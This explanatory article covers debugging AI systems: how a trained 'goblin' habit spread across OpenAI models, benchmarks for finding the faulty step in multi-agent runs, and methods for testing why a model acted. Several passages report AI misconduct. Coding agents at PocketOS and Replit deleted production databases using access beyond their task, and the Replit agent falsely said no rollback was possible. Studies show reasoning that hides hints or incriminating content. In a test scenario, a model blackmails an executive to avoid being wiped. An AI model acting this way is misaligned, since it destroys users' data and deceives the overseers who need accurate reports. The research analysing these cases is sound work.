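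The habit can spread because all the personalities share one model. Their instructions change the text the model receives, but training adjusts the same weights whichever instructions are present. Those adjustments can also affect other conversations unless something in training discourages goblins there.

Some highly rewarded answers mentioned goblins, so the model mentioned them more often. OpenAI then used model-written answers for supervised fine-tuning, which made the next model even more likely to mention goblins. When OpenAI staff searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, they found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". They also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

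An experiment on small open models suggests that this reuse may have mattered a great deal. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models to mention goblins under various standing instructions and then tested them under others. When the training instruction was "You are a helpful assistant", the habit spread widely. A Llama model trained this way mentioned goblins in 60% of answers under that instruction and 51% under the others. When the training instruction was the opening sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, the habit stayed mostly within that prompt, where the rate of goblin mentions was 62 percentage points higher than under the rest.

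That result seems to conflict with OpenAI's account, but another experiment by Zhao and colleagues may reconcile the two. When they trained a model on goblins only under a distinctive persona, goblins appeared in 0.4% of answers under other instructions, averaged over three personas. When they first trained the model on goblins with no standing instructions, the rate was already 46%, and the same persona training raised it to 68%. Goblins in OpenAI's ordinary fine-tuning data could have had the same effect as that first stage, making it easier for behavior rewarded under the Nerdy persona to spread. The comparison is loose, because Zhao and colleagues trained their models on examples rather than with rewards, and their models were far smaller than ChatGPT's.

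### A prompt instruction for GPT-5.5

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and goblins became less common in GPT-5.4's answers. OpenAI also removed the reward signal from training and filtered examples with creature words out of its data. But OpenAI had started training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause. Although GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy setting, goblins appeared more often in its answers than in GPT-5.4's.

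OpenAI's employees noticed this as soon as they began testing GPT-5.5 in Codex. The quickest remedy was to add a line to the agent's standing instructions, which takes effect on the next request and needs no training. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reports that the line, which appeared twice in the prompt, barred the model from talking about goblins, five other named creatures, or any other animals unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant".

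Such an instruction leaves the underlying tendency in place. OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without it, for users who want the goblin references back. Instructions may also only partly suppress a trained habit. In another test by Zhao and colleagues, a small model trained to accept harmful requests accepted all of them when it had no standing instructions. Adding a prompt with instructions to refuse reduced the acceptance rate to 26%, while the original model refused every time.

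### Rolling back a model and rolling back code

In November 2025, Cloudflare restored an old configuration file without changing the rest of its software. OpenAI could not remove a single change from the GPT-4o update in the same way, because training had combined all the changes into one set of weights. It had to restore an entire earlier model, which removed the update's improvements along with its flattery.

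According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI returned to a version from late March called GG. GG was one of the last couple of updates, which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had described as too sycophantic. OpenAI kept it because going back further would have lost the gains in mathematics, science and coding that GG had brought. A team that rolls back code faces the same trade-off if it has bundled many changes into one release, but it can usually revert only the faulty one.

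OpenAI had no good version to restore for the goblin habit, which had grown over several generations of models. Going back to a model from before GPT-5.1 would have meant losing months of progress. It would also have left the same examples in the training data for the next model to learn from.

Engels and Nanda (2026) report that filtering fine-tuning data often works surprisingly poorly, in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* They studied unwanted traits that Google's Gemini had picked up from the model that wrote its training examples, including confusion about the date. For some small sets of prompts, having a different model write the answers removed the trait, but dropping those prompts from the training data did not. A filter that deletes every "goblin" could likewise leave answers in the same playful style. OpenAI has a better chance of eliminating the habit than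 a team that only filters, because it also removed the reward that had favoured the creatures.

Researchers are working on ways to catch such habits during training. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a method for measuring which pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait more common. OpenAI had to work this out afterwards from old reward scores. Zhao and colleagues penalise a model during training if its answers under the default prompt drift from what they were before. With this penalty, their Llama model still mentioned goblins in 64% of answers under the training prompt, but in only 6% under other prompts, compared with 51% without it. Engineers can use the penalty without knowing which habit to look for, but they need a starting model without the habit, because the penalty preserves the model's existing default behaviour, which by GPT-5.5 included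 mentioning goblins.

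## Finding the step at which a run went wrong

OpenAI traced the goblin habit by comparing many answers. An engineer debugging one failed run often has only a single trace of several dozen steps, and must work out which step caused the failure.

Failures in conventional software are easier to trace because developers can usually reproduce them. They write a failing test and rerun it while changing one thing at a time. If a program has had 1,000 changes since it last worked, they can test the version in the middle, rule out half the changes and repeat, which finds the faulty change in about ten tests. Other techniques reduce a failing input to the part that triggers the fault, or compare the lines of code that run in failing and passing tests. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* that such techniques assume largely deterministic components.

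Rerunning an agent may not reproduce its failure. Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, collected 536 failures of multi-agent systems, in which several agents with different roles pass messages to one another. When they reran the tasks from the start, the same failure recurred only 68% of the time, even at temperature zero. If a faulty program failed its test only that often, one pass would be weak evidence that a version worked. A developer would need about four passes in a row at every stage of the search to cut the risk of a wrong conclusion there to 1%.

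### Two definitions of the decisive step

Chen and colleagues built a benchmark called TraceElephant, which defines the decisive step as the earliest one at which failure becomes inevitable. Let T≤t be the first t steps of a failed run, and let C(T≤t) be the set of all the ways the system could continue from there. The outcome Ω is 1 if a run succeeds and 0 if it fails. The decisive step is then

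t* = min { t : Ω(T≤t followed by T′) = 0 for every T′ in C(T≤t) }

To illustrate their trace format, Chen and colleagues use a six-step run in which a system plans a three-day trip to Walt Disney World. Nothing goes wrong in that run, but suppose the planner made a mistake and the verifier missed it. The last column below gives invented chances of success after each step. The verifier catches 80% of mistakes. A run succeeds 90% of the time if it contains no mistake or the verifier catches the mistake, and 5% of the time if the verifier misses it, because the planner may still notice the problem when writing the answer.

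| Step | Component | What happens | Chance of success afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planner | Divides the request into smaller tasks | 90% |
| 2 | Search agent | Finds the names of the parks | 90% |
| 3 | Search agent | Finds that a standard ticket covers one park per day | 90% |
| 4 | Planner | Puts two parks on day 1, with standard tickets | 73% |
| 5 | Verifier | Approves the plan | 5% |
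| 6 | Planner | Sends the plan to the user | 0% |

The first visible mistake is in step 4, but the run could still have succeeded because the verifier was supposed to check the plan. TraceElephant's label would be step 5. A literal reading of the formula would give step 6, since a language model can always reach a different conclusion before it answers. Chen and colleagues avoid this with a rule that if a later component is responsible for catching a mistake, the decisive step is the one where that component fails to catch it.

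The rule works best when the verifier is reasonably good. If the verifier in this example caught only 10% of mistakes, the chance of success would already drop to 13.5% after step 4, and it would be odd to blame the verifier for losing that small remaining chance.

Who&When, an older and more widely used benchmark, instead defines a step as a decisive error if the run would have succeeded had the agent acted correctly at that step and the later steps followed from that. If several steps qualify, the earliest gets the label. In the Disney run, this is step 4.

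For Anna Berg's refund, Who&When's definition gives step 3, where the model picked Anders. TraceElephant's definition gives step 5, where the model requested the refund, because until then it could have gone back to the search result. If the payment tool had been supposed to compare the sender's address with the account, the answer would be step 6. These answers lead to different repairs, such as fuller search results for step 3 or a check in the payment tool for step 6.

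### From 9% to 39% on long runs

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the task of automatically finding the agent and step responsible for a failure, along with a benchmark called Who&When. The benchmark contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems, which were trying to answer questions that required web searches, files and several stages of reasoning. In 126 of the runs, a program had assembled the team of agents, and these runs have at most ten steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-crafted system in which an orchestrator directs specialists such as a web-browsing agent, and have up to 130 steps.

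Three experts labelled each failure with the agent and step responsible, and the reason. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels and discussed those until they agreed. The work took about 84 hours, or 27 minutes per failure, which is a good reason to automate it.

Zhang and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o look for the mistake in each trace in three ways: reading the whole trace at once, reading one step at a time and stopping at the first mistake, or repeatedly narrowing the trace to the half it judged to contain the mistake. The best method for finding the agent at fault was right 53.5% of the time, but the best for finding the step was right only 14.2% of the time. On the long Magentic-One runs, no method found the step in more than 8.8% of cases, compared with 4% for random guesses. On short runs, GPT-4o did worse than chance when it read the whole trace at once.

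Repeated halving works well on code because a test determines which half to keep. Here a model had to judge which half contained the faulty step, and one wrong judgement permanently discards that step. A run of 32 steps requires five correct judgements in a row, so a model that gets each one right 80% of the time will find the faulty step in only about a third of runs.

The methods were more useful when their labels were aggregated across runs. All three correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the source of the most decisive errors in Magentic-One. The labels can therefore help a team decide which component to improve first, even though they are too unreliable to explain a single complaint.

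Newer models are much better at finding the step. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) reports results for five large models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest on the hand-crafted runs, with 39.29%, and GPT-5.6 Terra scored highest on the shorter generated runs, with 52.38%.

The scores are less precise than their decimals suggest. All the scores for the hand-crafted runs are multiples of 1/28, and all those for the generated runs are multiples of 1/63, so the researchers seem to have tested the models on about half of the benchmark. If so, the five models found the step in 7 to 11 of the 28 hand-crafted runs and 27 to 33 of the 63 generated ones. With so few cases, a score of 11 out of 28 is compatible with a true success rate from about 24% to 58%. The results show clear progress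 since GPT-4o, but they are very weak evidence of which of the five models is best.

### Information that small models do not express

Zheng and colleagues also tested whether seven small open models, the largest with 7 billion parameters, held information about the faulty step that didn't reach their answers. As a model reads a trace, it represents each token by long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers trained a linear probe on the activations at the end of every step. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results to score the step. On a new trace, the step with the highest score is the probe's prediction of the faulty step.

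The probes did much better than the models' own answers. With the best of three prompts, Qwen 7B named the right step in 9 of the 63 generated runs, while a probe of its activations identified it in 30. In the 28 hand-crafted runs, the model named the right step in 2 and the probe identified it in 8. Zheng and colleagues call this a "knows-but-won't-say gap".

That phrase overstates the evidence, because only the probe was trained on labelled failures. A probe can also learn patterns in the benchmark that have nothing to do with understanding a particular failure, such as that decisive steps in Magentic-One tend to come early. A classifier given only each step's position and the agent's name would show how much such patterns contribute, but the paper reports no such comparison. It also doesn't explain how the researchers chose which probe to report, although they trained two for every layer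 of each model.

Another experiment supports their view more directly. Attention heads are parts of a model that determine which earlier text it draws on. The researchers found heads whose attention often landed on the faulty step, and fed the step these heads attended to most into the parts of the model that produce its answer. This beat the best prompt for all seven models on both kinds of run, although some gains were tiny, such as Qwen 7B's rise from 2 correct answers to 3 on the hand-crafted runs. The method needs access to a model's internals, so a company that rents a closed model can't use it.

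### What a fuller trace adds

Who&When stores what each agent wrote but not what it received. Chen and colleagues judged that in at least 21% of its cases, developers could not reliably find the cause of the failure from this record.

TraceElephant includes the inputs. Chen and colleagues ran three systems 380 times and kept the 220 runs that failed. Of these, 91 came from Magentic-One and 85 from Captain-Agent, which assembles a team of agents for each task. The remaining 44 came from SWE-Agent, a single agent that repairs software. Chen and colleagues count its planning and tool use as separate components. Each trace also includes metadata about the task, the agents' configuration and the system's design, and comes with an environment in which researchers can rerun the system.

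In the main experiments, GPT-4o acted as an agent that could open individual steps of a trace. It also had the correct answer to the task or, for software repairs, the test results.

| Evidence | Found the agent | Found the step |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Outputs and metadata | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs and inputs | 57% | 23% |
| Full trace | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Full trace and replay | 66.7% | 33.3% |

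Adding both inputs and metadata raised step accuracy by 13 points, more than the sum of their separate effects. One likely reason is that an engineer needs to know what an agent was supposed to do before using its input to judge whether it did so. GPT-4o still missed the step in more than two-thirds of the runs, but guessing would have been far worse, because the failures from the two multi-agent systems had an average of 25 possible steps, according to *ReCast* (2026).

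Replay added three percentage points, or about seven of the 220 runs. The attributing agent proposed up to three suspect steps. It then restarted the run from each one, with the input modified to steer the system away from the supposed mistake, and checked whether the next three steps went as expected. Because the replay did not continue to the end of the task, it tested whether a change helped locally, not whether it would have saved the run.

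In Magentic-One runs, GPT-4o found 52% of the decisive steps in the last third of a run but only 8% of those in the first third. This is a problem because most of Magentic-One's decisive steps come early. An early mistake, such as a poor division of the task, may do no visible harm until a search fails 20 steps later.

Even experts don't always agree on the step. Before TraceElephant's three annotators discussed their labels, their agreement was 0.72 for agents and 0.64 for steps on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. A common rule of thumb treats 0.8 as reliable and about 0.67 as the minimum for tentative conclusions, so the step labels fell just short. The annotators settled the uncertain cases by discussion, but another group might choose different labels.

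### Runs with several culprits

The benchmarks are built on the assumption that each failure has one decisive step. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption by having three experts independently examine every step of 289 runs and mark the steps that had caused the failure. Of the steps marked by at least one expert, 56.1% were marked by only one and 16.2% by all three. One reason for the disagreement is that people have different views of how an agent should approach a task. An analyst who expects the agent to search the web first will blame a different step from one who thinks it reasonable to start by writing code.

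Some of this disagreement probably comes from the instructions. The experts could mark as many steps as they liked and received no guidance on what a correct run looks like, whereas TraceElephant's annotators had a shared definition and had to choose one step. Annotators can use a definition to decide whether to blame the planner or the verifier, but not to decide whether the agent should have started with a web search.

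In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found related problems in Who&When. They reviewed 29 of its labels and considered 14 uncertain. In 9 of the 14 runs with uncertain labels, the system had made several attempts at the task, each with its own possible mistake. One run contained four attempts. In the first, the web-browsing agent tried to find a page by scrolling. In the second, it used a calendar, and the orchestrator told it to click on a control that did not exist. The browsing agent clicked on something unrelated instead of reporting the problem. Both agents made a mistake in that attempt, and correcting it would still leave the other three unexplained.

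Ma and colleagues also found 7 runs with no clear error at the labelled step. GPT-5's answers matched 53% of the labels the researchers considered certain but only 7% of the uncertain ones. That gap may be exaggerated, because the researchers examined the labels while comparing them with models' answers and may have been more likely to doubt labels the models had missed. Still, some of the answers counted as errors are probably reasonable.

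A run can also contain two mistakes that are each enough to ruin it. If the refund agent picks the wrong customer and the wrong amount, correcting only one still leaves a wrong refund. For such cases, *DCFA* (2026) defines the decisive error as the one whose correction reduces the failure most. This requires a measure of partial failure, which is easy to find for a sum of money but harder for a badly written report.

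An alternative is to list several steps that may have caused the failure. A study by In and colleagues scored models on how highly they ranked the steps that experts had marked, with more credit for steps that several experts agreed on. On the hand-crafted runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44, compared with 0.13 for a random ranking. A combination of Claude and two OpenAI models scored 0.50. The researchers conclude that earlier benchmarks made models look worse at this task than they are. Part of the improvement comes from more forgiving scoring, but an engineer can check three or four steps quickly, so a good shortlist may be enough.

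### Checking rules and tracing errors backwards

The simplest method is to give a model the whole trace and ask for the faulty step. Researchers have tried to improve on this by first giving the model better evidence. *AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft system of the same name that writes constraints a correct run should satisfy, checks them at each step, and logs every violation with the evidence for it. A judge model then uses the log to choose the decisive step and the category of failure. For the refund agent, one constraint might be that any customer number it uses must belong to the sender of the email. The log would then flag step 3, and an engineer could check that entry without reading the rest of the trace.

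The Microsoft team labelled 170 failures from 11 settings, including incident management and tasks involving websites and files. AgentRx improved step accuracy over earlier methods by 75% on average. This is a relative gain, so an accuracy of 20% would rise to 35%. The approach should work best where correct behaviour follows clear rules, as with refunds, because it is harder to write a constraint that detects a poor research plan.

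*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes EMFA, a method that starts from the final symptom, such as a wrong answer, and works backwards through the information that went into it. EMFA also looks for loops in which agents repeat themselves without making progress. A model then judges which correction would have prevented the failure, without rerunning anything. With GPT-4o, EMFA found the faulty step in 32.8% of Who&When's hand-crafted runs and 50% of the generated ones. The large models that Zheng and colleagues tested with a simple prompt did about as well on half of the cases. Switching to a newer model may therefore help as much as an elaborate method, though three more recent open models all scored lower than GPT-4o when used in EMFA.

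### Comparing many runs

Statistical methods look for actions that are more common in failed runs than in successful ones. They adapt a debugging technique that compares the lines of code run by failing and passing tests. FAMAS, introduced in *Who is Introducing the Failure?* (2025), reruns a failed task many times and applies this type of analysis to the agents' actions.

Suppose an engineer reruns the refund task 20 times with a test account, and the agent pays Anders by mistake in two of them. Every run includes the customer search, so 10% of the runs with that action fail. Only the two failed runs include a request for Anders's orders, so 100% of the runs with that action fail, which makes it a likely source of the error. But the request to refund Anders also appears in only those two runs, so the engineer needs the order of the steps as well as the counts to tell the mistake from its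 consequence.

FAMAS requires a record of which runs succeeded and a way to identify the same action when agents word it differently. It also needs many full runs, especially when failures are rare. If the agent paid the wrong customer once in 500 runs, 20 reruns would probably contain no failure.

It is also unclear how well FAMAS works. Chen and colleagues could find no runnable code for it or for three other published methods. They tried to reproduce all four and could not match the reported results. Their versions may have differed from the originals in important details, but a team choosing a method today can't easily check whether they did.

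### Learning to score steps

*StepFinder* (Zhu, Wu et al., 2026) trained a small neural network to give every step an error score. A language model first converts the text of each step and the name of its agent into lists of numbers. The network then processes the sequence in both directions, so that later events can affect the score of an earlier step. An adjustment also favours early steps, since later anomalies are often consequences of earlier mistakes. StepFinder found the right step in 29.6% of the generated runs and 23% of the hand-crafted ones, and the right step was among its top three in about 60% and 30% respectively.

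StepFinder's main advantage is speed. It takes 0.61 seconds for a generated run, about a fifth as long as the fastest method that prompts GPT-4o, and it writes no text. A company could use it to score thousands of runs a day and have a person or a larger model examine only the most suspicious steps.

A network like this needs thousands of labelled failures, more than experts can label. Zhu and colleagues had a language model rewrite real failures with new mistakes in known places, which gave them 4,168 training runs. *AgenTracer* (2025) instead inserts a fault into a successful run. If the run then fails, the decisive step is already known. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) trains mainly on successful runs and flags steps that deviate from them. All three approaches are weaker when the real mistake looks normal. A fault inserted on purpose may be easier to spot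 than the choice of Anders, which would look ordinary if he had been the customer who wrote.

The table compares step accuracy on Who&When. Zheng and colleagues used only about half of the cases, so small differences from their figures mean little.

| Method | Hand-crafted runs | Generated runs |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 4% | 19% |
| GPT-4o reads the whole trace | 5% | 16% |
| StepFinder | 23% | 30% |
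| AgenTracer | 21% | 37% |
| EMFA, with GPT-4o | 33% | 50% |
| Best large model tested by Zheng and colleagues | 39% | 52% |

### Changing a step and replaying the rest

Developers can test whether a suspected step caused a failure by changing it and replaying the run from there. DoVer, a system from Ma and colleagues, divides a failed run into its separate attempts and has a model suggest a faulty step in each. It then edits the plan or instruction at that step and lets the agents continue. Success supports the hypothesis that the step was at fault, while failure counts against it if the agents followed the edit faithfully. In tests with Magentic-One, DoVer turned 18% to 28% of failed attempts into successes and confirmed or refuted 30% to 60% of its hypotheses.

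For such an experiment to be fair, everything before the edit must stay the same. Luan and colleagues' SymTrace records the result of every model call and tool call. To replay a run, it restarts the agents, checks that each request matches the original, and returns the recorded result. From the chosen step onwards, the models and tools run live. This raised the share of runs that reproduced the original failure from 68% to 81%. The rest still turned out differently because the live steps can vary.

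Luan and colleagues then compared ways of repairing the 536 failures. The best method that restarted the run from the beginning repaired 37, even with up to three attempts at each. A single change at a suspicious step, with everything before it held fixed, repaired 108. Full reruns often avoided the original failure but seldom succeeded, so most reruns must have gone wrong in some other way. An engineer who sees an error disappear on a rerun should also check the final result.

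Coding agents are the easiest to replay because an engineer can restore a software project to its exact starting state and use its tests to decide whether the run succeeded. *VERSE* (2026) uses this to make debugging agents more like debugging conventional software. It removes some of an agent's recorded actions and replays the others in a fresh copy of the project, keeping the shorter version only if the same tests still fail. The study found that reading a trace identifies the kind of failure far more reliably than the step that caused it, so finding the step requires replaying actions. *VERSE* also counts a repair only if a second replay succeeds.

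Even two successes would prove little in Anna's case, because the agent may choose correctly nine times out of ten anyway. Suppose adding email addresses to the search result raises the success rate from 90% to 99%. By the formula used earlier for Claude's server faults, an engineer would need about 97 replays with the change and 97 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. The replays can start just before step 3 to save some time, but they must use a simulated payment service so that the shop doesn't pay Anders again.

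## Reconstructing the reasons for one output

An engineer may know which step ruined a run and still not know why the model took it. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that on 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use for bookings and payments. One command did all the damage, so nobody had to search for the decisive step, but the only direct explanation of why the agent sent that command came from the agent itself.

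### A database deleted by one command

The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, reports that the agent was working in staging, a copy of the system meant for testing, when it hit a credential mismatch. It looked for an access token, found one in a file unrelated to its task, and sent a request to Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. The request contained the token, the operation `volumeDelete` and the identifier of a storage volume. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's account by Abdelwahab, reproduces the command and confirms that the token was valid.

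The two companies had reason to blame each other, so their agreement on the command is good evidence. But the command contains an identifier and no reference to staging or production, so it would look the same whatever the model took the volume to be.

The request worked because the token had permission to delete data. Crane had created it to add and remove web domains and did not know about that permission. He writes that every Railway token has full powers. Abdelwahab replies that Railway offers narrower tokens, but admits that its interface made the broadest kind the easiest to create. Railway's API also deleted volumes immediately, while its dashboard gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion. The backups seemed to be gone too, so PocketOS first restored a three-month-old copy. Railway later recovered all the data and added the same 48-hour delay to API deletions.

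An engineer can check each of these facts, as with the chain of causes at Cloudflare. Railway could also fix its part without knowing the model's reasons. The reasons are more useful to PocketOS, because the next agent with too much access may do something other than delete a volume.

### Asking the agent

When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had verified nothing. It also listed the rules it had broken. Crane treats this as a confession, calling it "the agent on the record, in writing".

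Investigators can check much of the confession against other records. The conversation shows whether anyone had asked for a deletion, the tool calls show whether the agent had opened Railway's documentation, and the prompt contains the rules. The agent's claims about what led to the command are harder to check. It wrote that it had guessed about staging and had decided on the deletion to "fix" the credential mismatch, but neither the command nor the permissions can confirm either claim. Futurism warned that Crane's account was not wholly reliable because it relies heavily on the agent's diagnosis of itself. Abdelwahab similarly writes that the agent considered deletion a reasonable step towards fixing something else, but offers no evidence beyond the agent's actions.

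To answer a question like Crane's, the model receives the conversation so far plus the question and writes a likely continuation. It processes the text of its earlier steps again, so some of the original calculation may influence the answer, but the answer need not match that calculation. A confession is a likely continuation of a conversation that contains strict rules, an action that breaks them and a request to explain it, whatever caused the action.

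When the AI Weirdness blogger told ChatGPT that it had recommended a giraffe for chief executive a month earlier, the chatbot apologised, although it had never given that advice.

An agent's claims about practical matters can be just as wrong. In July 2025 an agent on Replit, a platform for building software, deleted a production database even though its user had forbidden any changes. The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page records that the agent then wrongly claimed that a rollback was impossible. According to The Stack, a technology news site, Replit's quick-start guide described a rollback feature for database changes. A user who believes such a claim may give up on recoverable data.

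As a simple control on an agent's confession, an engineer could give the transcript to a different model and ask it to explain "its" action. If that model writes much the same confession, the original contains little that a reader couldn't have inferred from the transcript. The original may still be useful as a list of things to check.

A stack trace is the list of function calls in progress when a program fails. The software that runs the program copies this list from memory at the moment of failure, so it is normally accurate however badly the program has gone wrong. An agent's explanation, by contrast, comes afterwards from the same model that made the mistake.

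### Reading what the model wrote beforehand

Reasoning that a model writes before it acts is better evidence, because the model's later tokens depend on it. Neither Crane nor Abdelwahab quotes any from the PocketOS run, and providers often withhold it. Even when an engineer has this reasoning, it may omit things that influenced the decision.

In 2025, Anthropic researchers tested whether a model's reasoning mentions what influenced its answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions, then repeated them with a hint in the prompt, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is C. If a model switched to C, the hint had probably influenced it, and the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports the results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Reasoning that omitted the hint tended to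 be longer, so an explanation can look thorough and still be incomplete. Models that had learned through reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

Young repeated the test on 12 models with downloadable weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The hint changed the answer in 10,276 runs, or about 29% of the runs that included a hint. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in between 39.7% (ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash) and 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale) of these changed answers, depending on the model. Models were least likely to acknowledge hints that appealed to consistency with an earlier answer (35.5%) or to the user's opinion (53.9%). A model's family and training predicted its acknowledgment rate better than its size did.

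A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young infers that models recognise the hint's influence and suppress mention of it in the answer. The counts don't establish this, because a final answer is short and leaves out most of the reasoning anyway. Either way, a log with only the text shown to the user would lose most of these acknowledgements.

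The percentages also depend on the scoring rule, so a claim that a model is "39% faithful" means little without it. In another paper, Young (2026) applied three automatic classifiers to the same 10,276 runs, and their overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. On hints about the user's opinion, agreement between classifiers was as low as 0.06 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. One classifier may accept any mention of the hint, while another requires the reasoning to rely on it.

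### Why incomplete reasoning is still useful

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that hint tests understate how faithful reasoning is, because they count it as unfaithful if it omits the hint, even if everything it includes contributed to the answer. Engineers already use program logs, which are also incomplete.

The table shows how much an engineer should change their mind about whether a detail of the prompt influenced a decision, depending on whether the model mentions it as an influence. The engineer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that it did. I made up the assumption that a model mentions the detail as an influence in 1% of the cases where it had none. The two rates in the first column are close to Young's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

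| How often the model mentions a real influence | Chance of influence after a mention | Chance of influence after no mention |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 96% | 43% |
| 90% | 99% | 9% |

In both cases, a mention of an influence is strong evidence that it affected the output. The lack of a mention is evidence against an influence only if the model usually mentions its influences. The engineer would have a good lead if the refund agent had written "the first result has a kettle order, so this must be the customer". But the sequence of the search results could still have mattered even if the agent had written nothing about it.

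A model's written reasoning is also a more reliable guide to some decisions than to others. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. But a model may settle on an answer early and keep writing long afterwards. In a 2026 test of 11 models from six families, Dhoot found that the models followed simple hints without acknowledging them at well above the baseline rate. The rate stayed near the baseline for hints that the models could use only after some computation. Models have difficulty working through many steps without writing them down.

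Dhoot quotes Claude Opus 4.8 first concluding that the answer should be A and then writing, "Let me reconsider the biology to justify D." D was presumably the hinted answer. The reasoning is poor, but it gives an investigator a clear record of what went wrong.

Dhoot also separates how often a model follows a hint from how often it then fails to disclose having done so. A model that follows 40% of hints and leaves 10% of those cases undisclosed produces hidden influence in 4% of runs, the same rate as a model that follows 5% and leaves 80% of those undisclosed. The first model's reasoning is still far more useful after a failure.

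Choosing between Anders and Anna Berg is a simple decision that a model can make without writing anything, and written reasoning is least dependable in such cases. The PocketOS agent had to find a token, choose an operation and identify a volume, so its written reasoning would probably have revealed more about why it acted as it did. Written reasoning may reveal less in newer models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can control its written reasoning better than its predecessor and is less likely to include incriminating information in it.

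The closest equivalent in conventional software to a model's written reasoning is a print statement, which outputs a variable's actual value. Written reasoning does not directly report the model's internal values, but it is input to whatever the model writes next, so an engineer can edit it and see whether the output changes.

### Changing the input and sampling again

Experiments avoid the need to trust the model's account. For example, a customer asks for a refund six weeks after buying a lamp, past the shop's 30-day limit, and the agent grants it. The trace shows that the agent had retrieved an old document about extended returns at Christmas. The engineer reruns the decision 50 times from the prompt recorded just before it, and the agent grants the refund in 40 runs. With the document removed and everything else unchanged, it grants the refund in 5 of 50.

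The difference is 80% − 10%, or 70 percentage points. Its standard error, which measures how much the difference would vary between repetitions of the experiment, is

√(0.8 × 0.2/50 + 0.1 × 0.9/50) = √0.005 ≈ 0.071

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about 14 points, so the real effect is probably between 56 and 84 points. The document clearly makes refunds more likely. If the decision takes one model call with a 2,000-token prompt, the experiment uses about 200,000 input tokens, which is practical for one complaint but not for every run.

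This shows that the document makes the agent more likely to grant the refund, but not that it caused the grant in the original run. Without the document, the agent would still grant the refund 10% of the time. If the measured rates are exact, at least 70 of every 80 grants made with the document depend on it, so it probably caused this one, but further sampling cannot determine whether this particular grant would have happened anyway.

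Fixing the random seed doesn't isolate the document's effect either, because removing the document changes the probabilities used to select tokens. After the first different word, the two runs apply the same random numbers to different texts. The rerun is a fair sample of what the agent does without the document, but it differs from the original run in more than the missing document.

The engineer should also check which aspect of the document mattered. Removing it shortens the prompt and also takes away any sign that the shop makes exceptions. Replacing it with an irrelevant document of the same length would test whether the length mattered, and deleting only the sentence about Christmas would test whether the sign of an exception did.

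An engineer could use the same method to test the PocketOS agent's confession by restoring the conversation in a sandbox with an imitation of Railway's API and counting how often the agent deletes the volume. The engineer could then repeat the test with a line added to the prompt saying that the volume also holds production data. If deletions fell from 30 in 100 runs to none, the claim about a mistaken guess would become much more believable, but if they stayed at 30, it would be doubtful. Neither Crane nor Abdelwahab reports such a test.

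A programmer does something similar with a debugger by pausing a program, changing a variable and letting it continue. One run with each value is enough for a deterministic program, but an agent requires dozens of runs with each. The result is a pair of percentages, one for each value.

### Resampling one sentence of reasoning

An engineer can also apply this method to the reasoning itself. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, cut a model's reasoning off just before a chosen sentence and let the model continue from there 100 times. They then compare the outcomes of continuations that replace the sentence with something different in meaning against the outcomes when the original sentence stays. The difference is a measure called Kullback–Leibler divergence,

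D(p ‖ q) = Σ pₖ ln(pₖ/qₖ)

where pₖ is the probability of outcome k without the sentence and qₖ the probability with it. It is zero if the sentence makes no difference. The comparison has to leave out continuations that merely reword the sentence. *Thought Anchors* (2025), an earlier paper on the method, found that the context often constrains a sentence so tightly that the model writes nearly the same thing again.

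Macar and colleagues used a fictional scenario in which an AI system at a consulting firm reads the staff's emails. It learns that an executive named Kyle plans to wipe it at 5 p.m. and is having an affair. Some models threaten to expose him. Their reasoning may include sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", which looks like a motive. The researchers took 20 runs that ended in blackmail from each of four open models and resampled every sentence.

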